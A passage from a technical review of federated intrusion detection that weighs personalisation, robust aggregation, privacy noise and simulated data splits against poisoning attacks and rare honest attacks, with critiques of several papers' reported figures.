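| 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | −3.3 | 7.3 |

A small $\lambda$ preserves the hospital's recall on the worm and protects it from the attacker, but the hospital then learns little from the others about the older attack. Because the same $\lambda$ applies to every parameter, the hospital cannot keep these benefits and also learn much from the others.

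A site with no worm traffic has no data favouring one value over another, so at any $\lambda$ above 0 its personal model ends up at the global value, which is 0 if the server ignored the hospital and −10 if the attacker succeeded. Ditto preserves what a site has learned from its own data, but the sites that most need the hospital's warning get only what the server accepts into the global model.

### How closely to tie a site to the others

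For a simple problem in which each site estimates one number, Li and colleagues worked out the best penalty weight:

$$\lambda^\star=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{K}{K\tau^2+\frac{K_a}{K-1}(\tau_a^2-\tau^2)} .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in a sample, $n$ is the number of samples per site and $K$ is the number of sites, $K_a$ of them malicious. Honest sites' true values vary by $\tau^2$ and malicious ones by $\tau_a^2$. With ten sites, $\sigma^2=4$, $n=10$ and $\tau^2=1$, the best $\lambda$ is 0.4 if no site is malicious. If three are malicious, with $\tau_a^2=31$, it falls to 0.2. Quadrupling the samples per site would divide either value by four.

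The formula gives the best value for the average site. The hospital differs from the others more than most sites do, so a smaller value would suit it better. In the experiments, each site chose $\lambda$ by testing a few values on its own validation data. This would help the hospital only if those data contained enough worm traffic. Li and colleagues also assumed that sites can tell whether an attack on the federation is strong.

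These are the average accuracies at honest sites on FEMNIST. In model replacement, the attackers enlarge their updates to dominate the average.

| Attack | Global model | Local training only | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| Random labels at 50% of sites | 72.7% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| Random labels at 80% of sites | 57.4% | 60.7% | 67.2% |
| Model replacement by 20% of sites | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

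Ditto does well throughout, but in the last row it only matches training alone, so the honest sites gained nothing from one another. Adding norm clipping to the global model raised Ditto's accuracy from 65.0% to 67.2% in a similar run. Li and colleagues left backdoor attacks to future work.

Sometimes a site should not collaborate at all. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, studied a site that gives the other sites' loss a weight $c$ between 0 (training alone) and 1 (full collaboration). Leaving out constants, the best choice is about

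$$c^\star\approx\frac{\sqrt{P/m}-\Phi}{(f/n)\,G^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. $P$ measures the complexity of the model, $m$ is the site's number of samples, $\Phi$ is how far its data differ from the honest average, $f/n$ is the malicious share and $G^2$ is the spread of the honest gradients. Once $\Phi$ exceeds $\sqrt{P/m}$, the site does best alone. In tests with 20 sites on phishing data and handwritten digits, full collaboration gave accuracies below 50% when nine sites were malicious, even with a strong robust rule.

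A hospital with a lot of unusual traffic could well fall into this category. It could ignore the federation's model without losing anything, but if it also stopped sending updates, the federation would be much worse off.

### Keeping and spreading in intrusion detection

In *Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection*, Azad and Atkison (2026) measured the two goals separately on CICIDS2017. They divided the traffic among six sites in two regions. Most examples of each main attack type went to one region and, within it, to one site. The sites trained a global model, adapted it within each region and then fine-tuned it on their own data. The table shows macro-F1 over eight classes, first on each site's own kind of traffic and then on traffic from the whole federation.

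| Training | Own traffic | Whole federation's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Personalised | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| FedAvg | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Personalised models did better than the shared model on their own site's traffic, but the shared model was better at recognising attacks that had mostly hit other sites. On their own site's traffic, the personalised models beat purely local ones by only 0.003, well within the variation between runs. Their advantage over local training was the knowledge they retained from other sites. The rarest classes remained difficult even on a site's own traffic, with a recall of 56% for botnet traffic and 31% for a class with 14 test samples. Azad and Atkison did not test poisoning.

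In the oilfield experiments by Aljumaily and colleagues, sharing a model through plain averaging raised macro-F1 to 0.706, from 0.536 with local training. The shared model also had higher recall than one representative site's own model, at 100% instead of 73% for man-in-the-middle attacks and 61% instead of 38% for password attacks. A robust aggregation rule can block this kind of transfer. Even with no attackers present, multi-Krum accepted 93.5% of updates from the most typical third of sites but only 40.7% from the most atypical third. A personal model would spare the atypical sites from that loss, but other sites would still miss what they could have learned from them.

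Clustering is a compromise in which sites share knowledge within a group. RADAR forms these groups using peer scores. In *Hybrid clustering-guided federated learning for robust intrusion detection* (García-Sáez, Ruiz-Villafranca and colleagues, 2026), each site instead summarises its model's outputs in a compact statistical signature. The server groups similar signatures into "families" and trains an expert model for each. Sites that fit no family receive a global fallback model, so a hospital with no similar sites would lose the benefit of specialisation. The design addresses uneven data rather than poisoning, and an attacker could presumably join a family by sending a false signature. The abstract reports an F1 score up to 19.9% higher than standard methods on three datasets, but the paper's list of contributions gives a gain of up to 12%.

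### Personalised detectors under attack

*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) combines personalisation with a poisoning filter. Sites share the layers that extract features from traffic, but each keeps its own final classifier. An auditor models the updates as a mixture of bell curves and flags outliers, allowing for how much updates normally vary in each direction. The main test used traffic from the Mirai and BASHLITE botnets and 20 sites, half of which had no attack samples.

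| Attack | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | SecureDyn-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| Attacks relabelled as benign | 92.6% | 53.1% | 98.1% |
| Enlarged updates | 46.4% | 46.0% | 98.2% |

The figures are accuracies. SecureDyn-FL clearly held up best under attack, but Soomro and colleagues excluded attackers who collude or adapt to the defence. They also tested the combined model on central data, so the results do not show how well the personal classifiers kept each site's own knowledge.

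Reputation can work against the personalised approach. Fernandes (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Intrusion Detection Systems through Personalised Federated Learning*, built a network without a central server, in which sites rate their neighbours and adapt the shared model to their own traffic. On recordings of nine attack scenarios, accuracy stayed around 80% with many classes, and the ratings limited the damage from corrupted updates. But the ratings depend partly on consistency between rounds, so a site that has just encountered a worm loses reputation, as it does in FLARE. Fernandes lists attacks that first appear during training as future work.

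Another option is to keep the sites' models separate and combine their predictions. The thesis *Federated Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Under Data Heterogeneity (non-Iid)* proposes an ensemble of personalised models, guided by their confidence, to help detect rare and site-specific attacks. A bank could then benefit from the hospital's model without averaging away what that model had learned about the worm. However, if the ensemble simply followed the most confident model, an attacker could submit one that classified the worm as harmless with 99.9% confidence.

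## An experiment combining privacy noise, the median and rare attacks

Most of the defences above need access to each site's update or model. Many organisations would object, because an update reveals a good deal about the data behind it. A hospital, for example, may not want whoever runs the server to know which attacks it is facing. In their oilfield experiments, Aljumaily and colleagues estimated each site's mix of attacks from its unprotected updates alone, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true mix. The class most over-represented at a site was among their top three guesses 70% of the time, against 20% by chance.

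A federation can protect the updates by adding random noise to them or by hiding them from the server with secure aggregation. Both make it harder to tell an honest outlier from an attacker. Noise spreads honest updates out, so ordinary sites also look unusual, and secure aggregation leaves the server with no individual updates to compare.

### The privacy budget

Differential privacy, from which FLAME takes its noise formula, limits how much any one record, or any one site, can affect what a training procedure releases. Let $M$ be the procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of data that differ in one record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

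$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$. Apart from the small allowance $\delta$, one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely at $\varepsilon=1$, and about 20 times at $\varepsilon=3$. Privacy loss adds up over training rounds (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*), so longer training needs more noise per round to stay within the same budget.

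A stricter version protects all of a site's data at once by letting $D$ and $D'$ differ in a whole site, which limits what a lone hospital can contribute. Suppose that without the hospital's worm traffic, training has a 1% chance of producing a detector that recognises the worm. With site-level privacy at $\varepsilon=1$, the hospital can raise that chance to about 2.7% at most, whatever rule the server uses. A federation therefore cannot both hide whether the hospital has seen the worm and reliably warn the other sites about it. Record-level privacy is less restrictive because the limit loosens with each extra record. With five worm records, the chance can grow by a factor of up to $e^5$, or about 148, which would take it past 100%, so the limit has no effect.

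Sites usually achieve record-level privacy with a method called DP-SGD. In each training step, a site computes a gradient $g_b$ for each of the $B$ records in a batch, shortens any gradient longer than $C$ to that length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum:

$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{b=1}^{B}g_b\min\Bigl(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_b\rVert}\Bigr)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

Clipping and noise both make rare attacks harder to learn. Clipping shortens the longest gradients most, and these tend to come from records the model still gets wrong. The noise is the same size whether the batch contains one worm record or fifty, so it obscures the classes with the fewest records first.

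### How noise changes the median

In the ten-site example, nine sites send 0 for the worm parameter and the tenth sends 10. In this experiment, every site also adds noise to its value before sending it. The table gives the mean result for the parameter over many repetitions, followed by the standard deviation of the result after the ± sign.

| Standard deviation of each site's noise | Mean | Median |
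|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 ± 0.3 | 0.14 ± 0.4 |
| 10 | 1 ± 3.2 | 0.9 ± 3.8 |

Noise lets some of the tenth site's signal through the median. It scatters the nine zeros, so one high value can raise the median slightly, and with enough noise the median behaves much like the mean. But by then the random error is about four times the signal, and the ratio is hardly better for the mean.

Rules that compare whole updates fail in a different way, because noise across all the parameters can hide a difference in one of them. In a small detector with 2,319 parameters, the size that Aljumaily and colleagues used, noise of standard deviation 1 on each parameter puts two ordinary sites' updates about 68 apart. The hospital's extra 10 on one parameter increases its distance from the others to 68.8, which is within the random variation. Krum would no longer single out the hospital, but it would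 also miss an attacker who sent −10.

### The experiment on UNSW-NB15

Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, measured how privacy noise and the median together affect individual attack classes. They divided 175,341 samples from UNSW-NB15 at random among ten sites. The sites trained with DP-SGD, and the server combined their updates by taking the coordinate-wise median. In the attacked runs, 20% or 40% of the sites either inverted their labels or corrupted their updates with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5.

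In the first runs at $\varepsilon=1$, F1 was 0.007 and the detector caught almost none of the rare attacks. Tory and colleagues traced most of the failure to the learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in each training step. They had kept it at 0.05 for every privacy level, and when the noise is strong, steps that large mostly follow the noise. When they matched the rate to the noise, F1 at $\varepsilon=1$ rose to 0.738. In a before-and-after comparison of rare classes, the loss's weighting of attacks also changed, so the learning rate may not explain all of the recovery there.

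Even after the repair, F1 fell from 0.954 without privacy to 0.738 at $\varepsilon=1$. Tory and colleagues also divided the detection rate of the worst-detected attack class by that of the best-detected one, and counted a ratio of 0.8 or more as fair. This ratio fell from 0.750 to 0.205. The table gives this ratio for their standard neural network.

| Attack | No privacy | $\varepsilon=3$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
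|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.473 | 0.205 |
| Inverted labels, 20% of sites | 0.822 | 0.498 | 0.393 |
| Inverted labels, 40% of sites | 0.829 | 0.581 | 0.408 |
| Noisy updates, 20% of sites | 0.763 | 0.484 | 0.205 |
| Noisy updates, 40% of sites | 0.774 | 0.509 | 0.205 |

### The overlap hypothesis

Tory and colleagues suggest an explanation for the results, which they call "geometric indistinguishability". Honest updates that carry information about rare attacks already differ from the majority. Privacy noise spreads them further, until they overlap with malicious updates and a robust rule can no longer preserve the honest updates while suppressing the malicious ones. They offer this as a hypothesis, not a theorem, and did not measure the overlap.

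The experiment by Tory and colleagues is a poor test of the claim. Every site had the same mix of traffic, so no site alone held a rare attack, and honest rare-attack updates did not form a separate group that could overlap with another. Tory and colleagues are probably right that uneven data would make matters worse. But much of the extra harm could come from the median itself, which suppresses an attack seen at a minority of sites even without noise.

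The privacy runs also all used the median, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the noise. Without privacy or attackers, the median left F1 at 0.954, so it probably did little harm on its own to these evenly divided data. The noise alone could explain the rest of the harm. Tory and colleagues cite earlier findings that DP-SGD harms under-represented classes more than common ones, even without a robust aggregation rule.

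The worm result is weaker still. At $\varepsilon=1$ the detector caught 20% of worms, which is only one of the five worm samples in the test data. That is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. The similar result in the attacked runs adds little if they used the same five samples. The evidence for shellcode is better. The detector caught 42 of the 80 test samples (52.5%), which puts the true recall between roughly 41% and 64%.

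It is also unclear what Tory and colleagues counted as a detection. Their loss function is the usual one for choosing between benign and attack. If they scored worms on that choice, the detector could catch a worm because it resembled a more common attack, without having learned anything from worm samples.

In the table, the fairness ratio never falls when sites attack, and it passes the 0.8 threshold only when some sites invert their labels. Tory and colleagues nevertheless write that attacks reduced it further. Their example at $\varepsilon=3$ compares an unattacked ratio of 0.516 from a second network with ratios of 0.581 and 0.509 from the standard network under attack. Both attacked ratios are higher than the standard network's own unattacked ratio of 0.473, and 0.581 is also higher than 0.516.

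The ratio can rise because the detector gets worse at its best class. If the detector catches 20% of worms and its detection rate for the best class drops from 98% to 49%, the ratio doubles from 0.20 to 0.41, even though the detector catches no more worms. A single extra detection can also double the ratio. With the best class at 98%, catching two of the five worms instead of one raises it from 0.20 to 0.41.

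The second network, the Cortical Memory System, has separate pathways meant to preserve signals from rare classes. Tory and colleagues report that it was 3.3 times as fair as the standard network at $\varepsilon=1$ when four of the ten sites inverted labels. But its fairness ratio was 0.67 and the standard network's was 0.41, which makes it about 1.6 times as fair. The 3.3 figure matches 0.67 divided by 0.204, the Cortical Memory System's ratio without an attack. That calculation compares the network with itself and would mean that the attack made it about three times as fair.

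Finally, the noise may have been too weak for the stated budget. Tory and colleagues give $\sigma=0.189$ at $\varepsilon=1$. If $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier in the DP-SGD formula, one record can shift the noisy sum by more than five times the noise's standard deviation. Anyone who saw that sum could usually tell whether the record was in the batch, and standard accounting would give a budget far above 1. Protection at $\varepsilon=1$ would then need much more noise, which would probably hurt detection of rare attacks more.

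### What theory says about the combination

Proofs support part of the intuition, but it matters who adds the noise. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier proof that noise added by the sites, combined with robust aggregation, causes an extra training error that neither causes alone. The paper then studies the gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data. More noise widened this gap under weak privacy and narrowed it under strong privacy. A model with a narrow gap can still be a poor detector, since one that has learned nothing about worms misses them equally in training data and new data.

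The interaction is milder if a trusted server adds the noise. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, proved a lower bound for site-level privacy with $n$ sites, $f$ of them malicious, and a model with $d$ parameters. If $F$ is the honest sites' average loss and $G^2$ measures how much their gradients differ, then in the worst case

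$$\mathbb E\lVert\nabla F(\hat x)\rVert^2\ge\Omega\!\left(\frac fn G^2+\Bigl(1+\frac fn\Bigr)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}\right).$$

The first term comes from malicious sites and the second from privacy. Attackers also increase the second term through the factor $1+f/n$, which is below 1.5 because they are a minority. Going from ten honest sites to a hundred cuts the privacy term to about a hundredth, so privacy adds most to the bound in small federations. Both terms grow with $G^2$, and so with the differences between honest sites. Xiang and colleagues also gave an algorithm that matches the bound, up to constants, for strongly convex losses. But the bound concerns average loss, and a model can miss a rare attack with little effect on its average loss.

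### An experiment that would separate the causes

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, ran the four combinations of aggregation rule and noise needed to test the hypothesis, but compared all four only under attack. In the attack, five of the 20 sites reversed and doubled their updates. The data were synthetic, with about 30% in the smaller of the two classes. The table gives the F1 score for that class. With averaging and no noise or attackers, the score was 0.722.

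| Rule | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.393 | 0.119 |

Privacy noise lowered the trimmed mean's score by 0.274 and averaging's by only 0.006. The attack had already reduced averaging's score to almost zero, so this difference may not show an interaction between the noise and the aggregation rule. In runs with few or no attackers, the trimmed mean's overall accuracy stayed close to that of averaging without an attack. But Nayak gives no F1 scores for the trimmed mean in those runs, so it is unclear how much the rule alone reduces performance on the smaller class.

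The loss is striking given how little privacy the noise provided. Nayak's approximate formula gives a privacy budget of about 9, but assumes each site takes part in only one round in 20. In the published algorithm, every site takes part in all 60 rounds, for which standard accounting gives a budget above 900.

A better experiment would start without attackers and measure rare-class recall $R$ for averaging and the median, each with and without noise. The interaction is

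$$I=\bigl(R_{\text{median}}-R_{\text{median}}^{\text{noise}}\bigr)-\bigl(R_{\text{average}}-R_{\text{average}}^{\text{noise}}\bigr).$$

If noise lowered recall from 90% to 60% under averaging and from 85% to 20% under the median, $I$ would be 35 percentage points, and combining noise with the median would do harm that noise alone does not explain. If recall under the median fell only to 55%, $I$ would be zero.

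The researchers would also need to vary how many sites hold the rare attack. If only one site in ten holds it, the median may remove its signal even without noise, so adding noise would cause no further loss. The hypothesis is easier to test with six or seven sites, because the median should then preserve the signal. Each combination needs its own learning rate, or the first failure in Tory and colleagues' study could recur in only some of them. All combinations should also have the same false-alarm rate. Adding malicious sites afterwards would show whether a rule that suppresses them also suppresses the honest sites that hold the rare attack.

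UNSW-NB15 has too few worms for this experiment. Telling a recall of 50% from one of 30% takes about 90 test samples per detector, which is more than half of all the worms in the dataset. It has 1,511 Shellcode samples, according to *Federated Naive Bayes with Real Mixture of Gaussians and Institutional Governance Regularization*, so setting aside a fifth for testing would give about 300.

### Checking sites that the server cannot see

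In some systems, such as *PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026), sites add noise to their intrusion detectors but each update stays visible, so the system can still compare and cluster the individual models to find poisoners. With up to 40% attackers, *PenTiDef* reports better accuracy and F1 than two earlier filters. Its detector only separates benign traffic from attacks, so these scores give little information about any rare type of attack.

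Secure aggregation removes this option. In the classic version, each pair of sites agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers cancel in the total, and *DisAgg* (2026) says the server learns the sum but nothing about any single update. In the ten-site example, the server sees a total of 10 for the worm parameter, and would see the same total if every site had sent 1. It therefore cannot ask the hospital about its unusual value, and the hospital's update counts at full weight, as would an attacker's.

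Newer protocols check updates without revealing them. In Aljumaily and colleagues' protocol, each site splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends each to a different server. The servers jointly test the update's length and direction and learn only whether it passes. The protocol works only if the servers do not collude, and it takes about 19 times as much communication as plain averaging.

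Hiding the update does not make the test any fairer. When Aljumaily and colleagues set the length limit at 1.5 times the length of the servers' own update, the test accepted 82.4% of updates from the most typical third of honest sites but only 33.7% from the most atypical third. With a limit of 3.5 times, it accepted over 99% from both groups.

*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes an approximate median without revealing the values. Small committees of participants jointly count how many values lie below a trial number, add noise to the count and use the result to choose the next trial number. Because they add the noise after the comparison, it does not spread out the honest updates. On handwritten characters with 11,850 participants, 24% of them malicious, this method reached 63.1% accuracy under one strong attack at $\varepsilon=100$. When participants added the noise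 themselves, the median reached 10% accuracy at the same $\varepsilon$.

That advantage depends on the number of participants. With ten trial numbers for a single parameter and a budget of $\varepsilon=1$, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 15. This hardly matters among thousands of participants, but with ten organisations it is larger than any possible count. Like an ordinary median, the private median also ignores a lone hospital.

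*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a server that reads every update but must prove cryptographically that it followed the published rule. An operator could therefore inspect the hospital's update and call its security team. The proof covers only whether the server followed the rule, so the server would pass even if the rule wrongly excluded the hospital. The public record also conceals which sites the server included, so the hospital could not learn from it that the server had left out its warning. Aljumaily and colleagues publish every decision, which lets a rejected hospital ask for a review. But if the length limit is strict, everyone can also see from repeated rejections that the hospital's traffic is unusual.

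## How far results depend on the way sites and attacks are simulated

Researchers who simulate a federation decide how to divide the data among the sites, which sites attack, and how long the attacks last. These choices can make the same attack look severe or almost harmless.

Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, studied this systematically for intrusion detectors. The damage ranged from severe to largely mitigated, depending on the dataset and the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training). They add that countering label flipping is not straightforward when sites' data differ. Their earlier paper, *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2024), found that targeted attacks in particular could still do significant harm. They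 also published their tools so that others can repeat the tests with different models, datasets and defences.

With the same attackers and the same averaging rule, an attack's success rate can be 0% or 100% depending on how many honest sites hold the attacked traffic. Suppose three of ten sites relabel worm traffic as benign, every site that has the worm holds 100 samples of it, and averaging works about as well as training on the pooled data. The detector flags traffic that it gives more than a 50% probability of being an attack. If all ten sites have the worm, 70% of the worm labels are correct, so the detector gives worm traffic a 70% probability and flags all of it. If only the three attackers and one honest site have it, 25% of the labels are correct and the detector misses all of it. Raising the alarm threshold to 80% would also bring the success rate to 100% when all ten sites have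 the worm.

### Five ways to build a test federation

The simplest way to simulate sites is to split a dataset among them at random, as in the UNSW-NB15 study of privacy noise. With ten sites and 1,000 samples of an attack, each site gets about 100. No site is unusual, so the test cannot show what a defence does to an honest outlier.

A Dirichlet split makes the sites uneven. For each class, the researcher draws $K$ random shares $q_1,\dots,q_K$ that add up to 1, one for each site, and hands out the samples in those proportions. The shares have the density

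$$p(q_1,\dots,q_K)\propto\prod_{k=1}^{K}q_k^{\alpha-1}.$$

A large $\alpha$ gives nearly equal shares, while a small one gives most of a class to one or two sites. The samples of a class all end up at a single site with probability

$$K\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{\alpha+j}{K\alpha+j},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples. Each factor is the chance that the next sample goes to the same site as the $j$ before it. The table applies this to ten sites and a class with 1,000 samples.

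| $\alpha$ | Typical deviation from an equal share of 10% | Chance that one site holds the whole class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percentage point | practically none |
| 1 | 9 points | practically none |
| 0.1 | 21 points | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 29 points | 51% |

Setting $\alpha=0.1$ almost never produces a site that alone holds an attack of this size, although papers often describe this setting as highly uneven. Even with 50 samples, the chance is only 3%.

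Researchers can make every site unusual by giving each one a class of its own. Doriguzzi-Corin, Sabel and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning in the Wild*, used CIC-DDoS2019, which contains 13 kinds of denial-of-service attack, and gave each site a different kind and a different amount of data. They call this "pathological" setting a worst case. Because no two sites share an attack, there is no ordinary majority for an unusual site to differ from. The split suits their study, which compares the speed and accuracy of training methods. In a test of defences, it would favour FoolsGold, which relies on honest sites differing, and work against FLAME, which relies on them agreeing.

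Another method gives each group of sites a different dataset, as in RADAR's test with four datasets. The differences between such groups can be large, since detectors built on one network's data usually perform poorly on other networks, according to *Generalizing intrusion detection for heterogeneous networks* (2022). But all the sites in a group share the same attacks. If a dataset went to a single site, that site might be the only one with some attack, but its benign traffic would be unusual too. If the server then dropped the site, a researcher could not tell whether the attack or the benign traffic was the reason.

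The most natural way to simulate sites is to give each one the traffic of one real device or network. Whether an attack appears at only one site then depends on what happened during recording. In the FedMADE test with 63 devices, even the rarest kind of attack had reached three of them.

| Method | Does a site ever hold an attack alone? |
|---|---|
| Random split | Practically never, unless the attack has only a few samples |
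| Dirichlet split | Rarely at $\alpha=0.1$, often at $\alpha=0.01$ |
| One class per site | Yes, every site does |
| One dataset per group of sites | No, because the group shares its attacks |
| One real device or network per site | Only if the recordings happen to include such a case |

### Nine real devices

In *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices*, Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2021) used N-BaIoT, the recordings of nine real commercial devices infected with Mirai and BASHLITE that Thein and colleagues also used. Eight sites each trained on one device, and the team tested the detector on the ninth to measure how well it handled equipment that was not in its training data. They held out each device in turn and repeated each arrangement five times, for a total of 45 runs.

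The devices' benign traffic differed. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce normal traffic and flags whatever it reproduces badly. When trained on a single device, it raised false alarms on 40% of a new device's benign traffic. Federated training cut this to about 8%.

The attacks differed much less between devices. BASHLITE infected all nine devices and Mirai seven of them, and Rey and colleagues labelled both "attack". A classifier trained on one device's labelled traffic still caught 97.8% of the attacks on a new device, compared with 99.8% for the best federated version. Losing one honest site would therefore affect the federation very little.

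The team also removed some of the natural differences between devices by giving each one the same class proportions and the same number of samples. Benign traffic made up between 1.6% and 16% of the original records, depending on the device. In the poisoning tests, 95% of the traffic was benign, so the thermostat's 13,113 benign samples had to appear about seven times each.

One, two or three of the eight sites then attacked in one of three ways:

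- They reversed all their labels.
- They multiplied their gradients by a negative number large enough to reverse the average update. A lone attacker used −15.
- They sent the old global model multiplied by a negative number, so that it cancelled the honest sites' copies in the average. A lone attacker used −7.

Without attackers, averaging gave the best results, the trimmed mean did slightly better than the median, and resampling, the forerunner of bucketing, improved the trimmed mean. With one attacker who manipulated gradients or cancelled the model, averaging consistently produced a detector that gave the same answer to everything. Such a detector has an F1 score of about 10% if it labels everything an attack and 0% if it labels everything benign.

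The median was the most robust method overall, but it was not reliable. With one attacker, its average F1 was 90% under reversed labels and 92% under model cancelling, but in each case at least one of the 45 runs scored 0%. With three attackers reversing their labels, the average fell to about 14%. The trimmed mean failed when there were more attackers than it was set to trim, and it could also score 0% against a single attacker reversing its labels. With resampling, a trimmed mean that removed two values at each end was about as weak as one that removed only one.

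Plain averaging did better than the robust rules against label flipping. Flipped labels tend to produce updates of ordinary size, so the honest majority can dilute them, while a robust rule may also discard useful values from honest sites. Researchers who tested only label flipping might therefore recommend averaging, while those who tested only model cancelling would reject it.

The training schedule may also have affected the results. In the poisoning tests, the server combined the models after every batch of 64 samples. Each batch contained about three attack samples on average, so honest updates varied by chance as well as by device. Rey and colleagues had increased the batch size from 8 in the earlier tests because this gave the robust rules smoother updates. They warn that the results vary a lot depending on which device is malicious, and that the average F1 sometimes rose when they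 added attackers.

### What SecureDyn-FL's scores leave out

The main test of SecureDyn-FL, the 2026 system that combines personal classifiers with a poisoning filter, uses the same recordings. Soomro and colleagues divided a reduced version of them among 20 sites in three ways: evenly, by a Dirichlet draw with $\alpha=0.1$, and with benign traffic at half the sites and attacks at the other half.

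Thein and colleagues also used 20 sites and the half-and-half split. Without attackers, averaging scored 97.9% in their study and 98.9% in the newer one, but the trimmed mean scored 78.1% and 97.5% respectively. The split is nominally the same, so the 19-point gap between the trimmed mean's scores probably comes from the training settings or from how many values each team trimmed. Either study alone would give readers the wrong idea of how much the trimmed mean harms honest sites.

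None of the three splits puts a rare attack at only one site. The reduced dataset has 7,000 to 9,000 samples of each of ten attack types. In the Dirichlet split, each site has 1,000 samples, which suggests that the team drew a mix of classes for each site instead of dividing each class among the sites. If the draw covered benign traffic and all ten attack types, a given type would end up at only one site about once in 100,000 tries.

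SecureDyn-FL's filter could well penalise such a site. Its auditor compares each update's distance from the centre of its cluster, $D_i$, with the previous round's:

$$\Delta D_i=|D_i(t)-D_i(t-1)| .$$

A large change counts against the site, and the server accepts, down-weights or rejects the update accordingly. A hospital that encounters a new worm would probably cause a large change. But each simulated site trains on fixed data, so no honest site in these tests suddenly encounters a new attack.

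Soomro and colleagues report accuracy, F1, attack success rate and, valuably, accuracy on the attacked class. In one test with uneven data and half the sites malicious, a version without the auditor had an overall accuracy of 94% but classified only 1.5% of the attacked class correctly. The full system classified 99.5% of that class correctly. Accuracy on the attacked class is a form of class recall, but the class in this test was not rare.

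Soomro and colleagues also use ROC curves to show how well the auditor separates malicious from honest sites at different thresholds. These curves include the rate of false accusations, but an operator cannot tell from a good average curve how many honest sites the chosen threshold excludes, or which ones. The curves come from the old KDDCup data, not from either of the two datasets in the main tests. The measures they define include neither a wrongful exclusion rate nor recall for each type of attack.

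The other dataset, ToN_IoT, does have a rare class. Man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder secretly relays traffic between two machines, make up 459 of its 89,518 test samples, or 0.5%. SecureDyn-FL reached about 98.6% accuracy on this dataset, which it could have done without detecting any of these attacks.

Several of the reported comparisons also need care:

- The text gives SecureDyn-FL the highest accuracy on the Dirichlet split without attackers, at 98.42%. The detailed results give it 97.42%, below plain averaging at 98.04%.
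- The headline accuracy of 99.01% comes from a run in which malicious sites sent identical poisoned models. Without attackers, on the same split, the system scored 98.40%.
- The claim that it learns faster than other systems rests on a plot whose caption describes the curves as synthetic, based on final accuracies.

Two competing methods fell to 47.06% accuracy under enlarged updates. That is exactly the share of attacks in the data, so their detectors probably labelled everything as an attack and would have scored perfectly if measured only by recall.

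### A test with one honest site and one matched attacker

A fair test has to include the case that these splits leave out. It could work as follows:

1. Choose an attack with enough test samples, and train the detector once with no examples of it at any site. If the detector catches the attack anyway, as it probably would with many N-BaIoT attacks, choose another.
2. Divide the remaining traffic by real device or network. Halfway through training, give all the training samples of the chosen attack to one honest site, which also keeps its ordinary traffic.
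3. Add an attacker with the same amount of new traffic, arriving in the same round, and a similar mix of ordinary traffic. In one version it labels the chosen attack as benign. In another it labels harmless new traffic as an attack, because a filter could pass the first version simply by favouring updates that raise more alarms.
4. Run the federation with neither site's new traffic, with only the honest site's, with only the attacker's and with both. Then swap the two sites' places and repeat, so that a quirk of one network doesn't decide the result.
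5. Set every detector to the same false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, and measure recall on the chosen attack.

ToN_IoT's man-in-the-middle class, with 593 training samples and 459 test samples, would be a reasonable candidate. A measured recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, although similar samples from the same incident would make the real margin wider.

The test needs two error rates. $E_h$ is the share of runs in which the server cuts the honest site's weight to less than half that of an ordinary site, and $E_a$ is the share in which the attacker keeps at least half an ordinary site's weight. For rules that assign no weights, such as the median, the researcher can check whether each site's new data changed recall by at least half as much as under averaging.

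| Defence | Honest site suppressed, $E_h$ | Attacker accepted, $E_a$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every update | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Drops every outlier | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Usually tells them apart | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The rows are invented, but they show why neither rate is enough on its own. A defence can bring either rate to zero without distinguishing the two sites. It does better than chance only if the two rates add up to less than 100%. If an attacker imitates an honest site perfectly, the sum stays at 100% for any server that relies on the updates.

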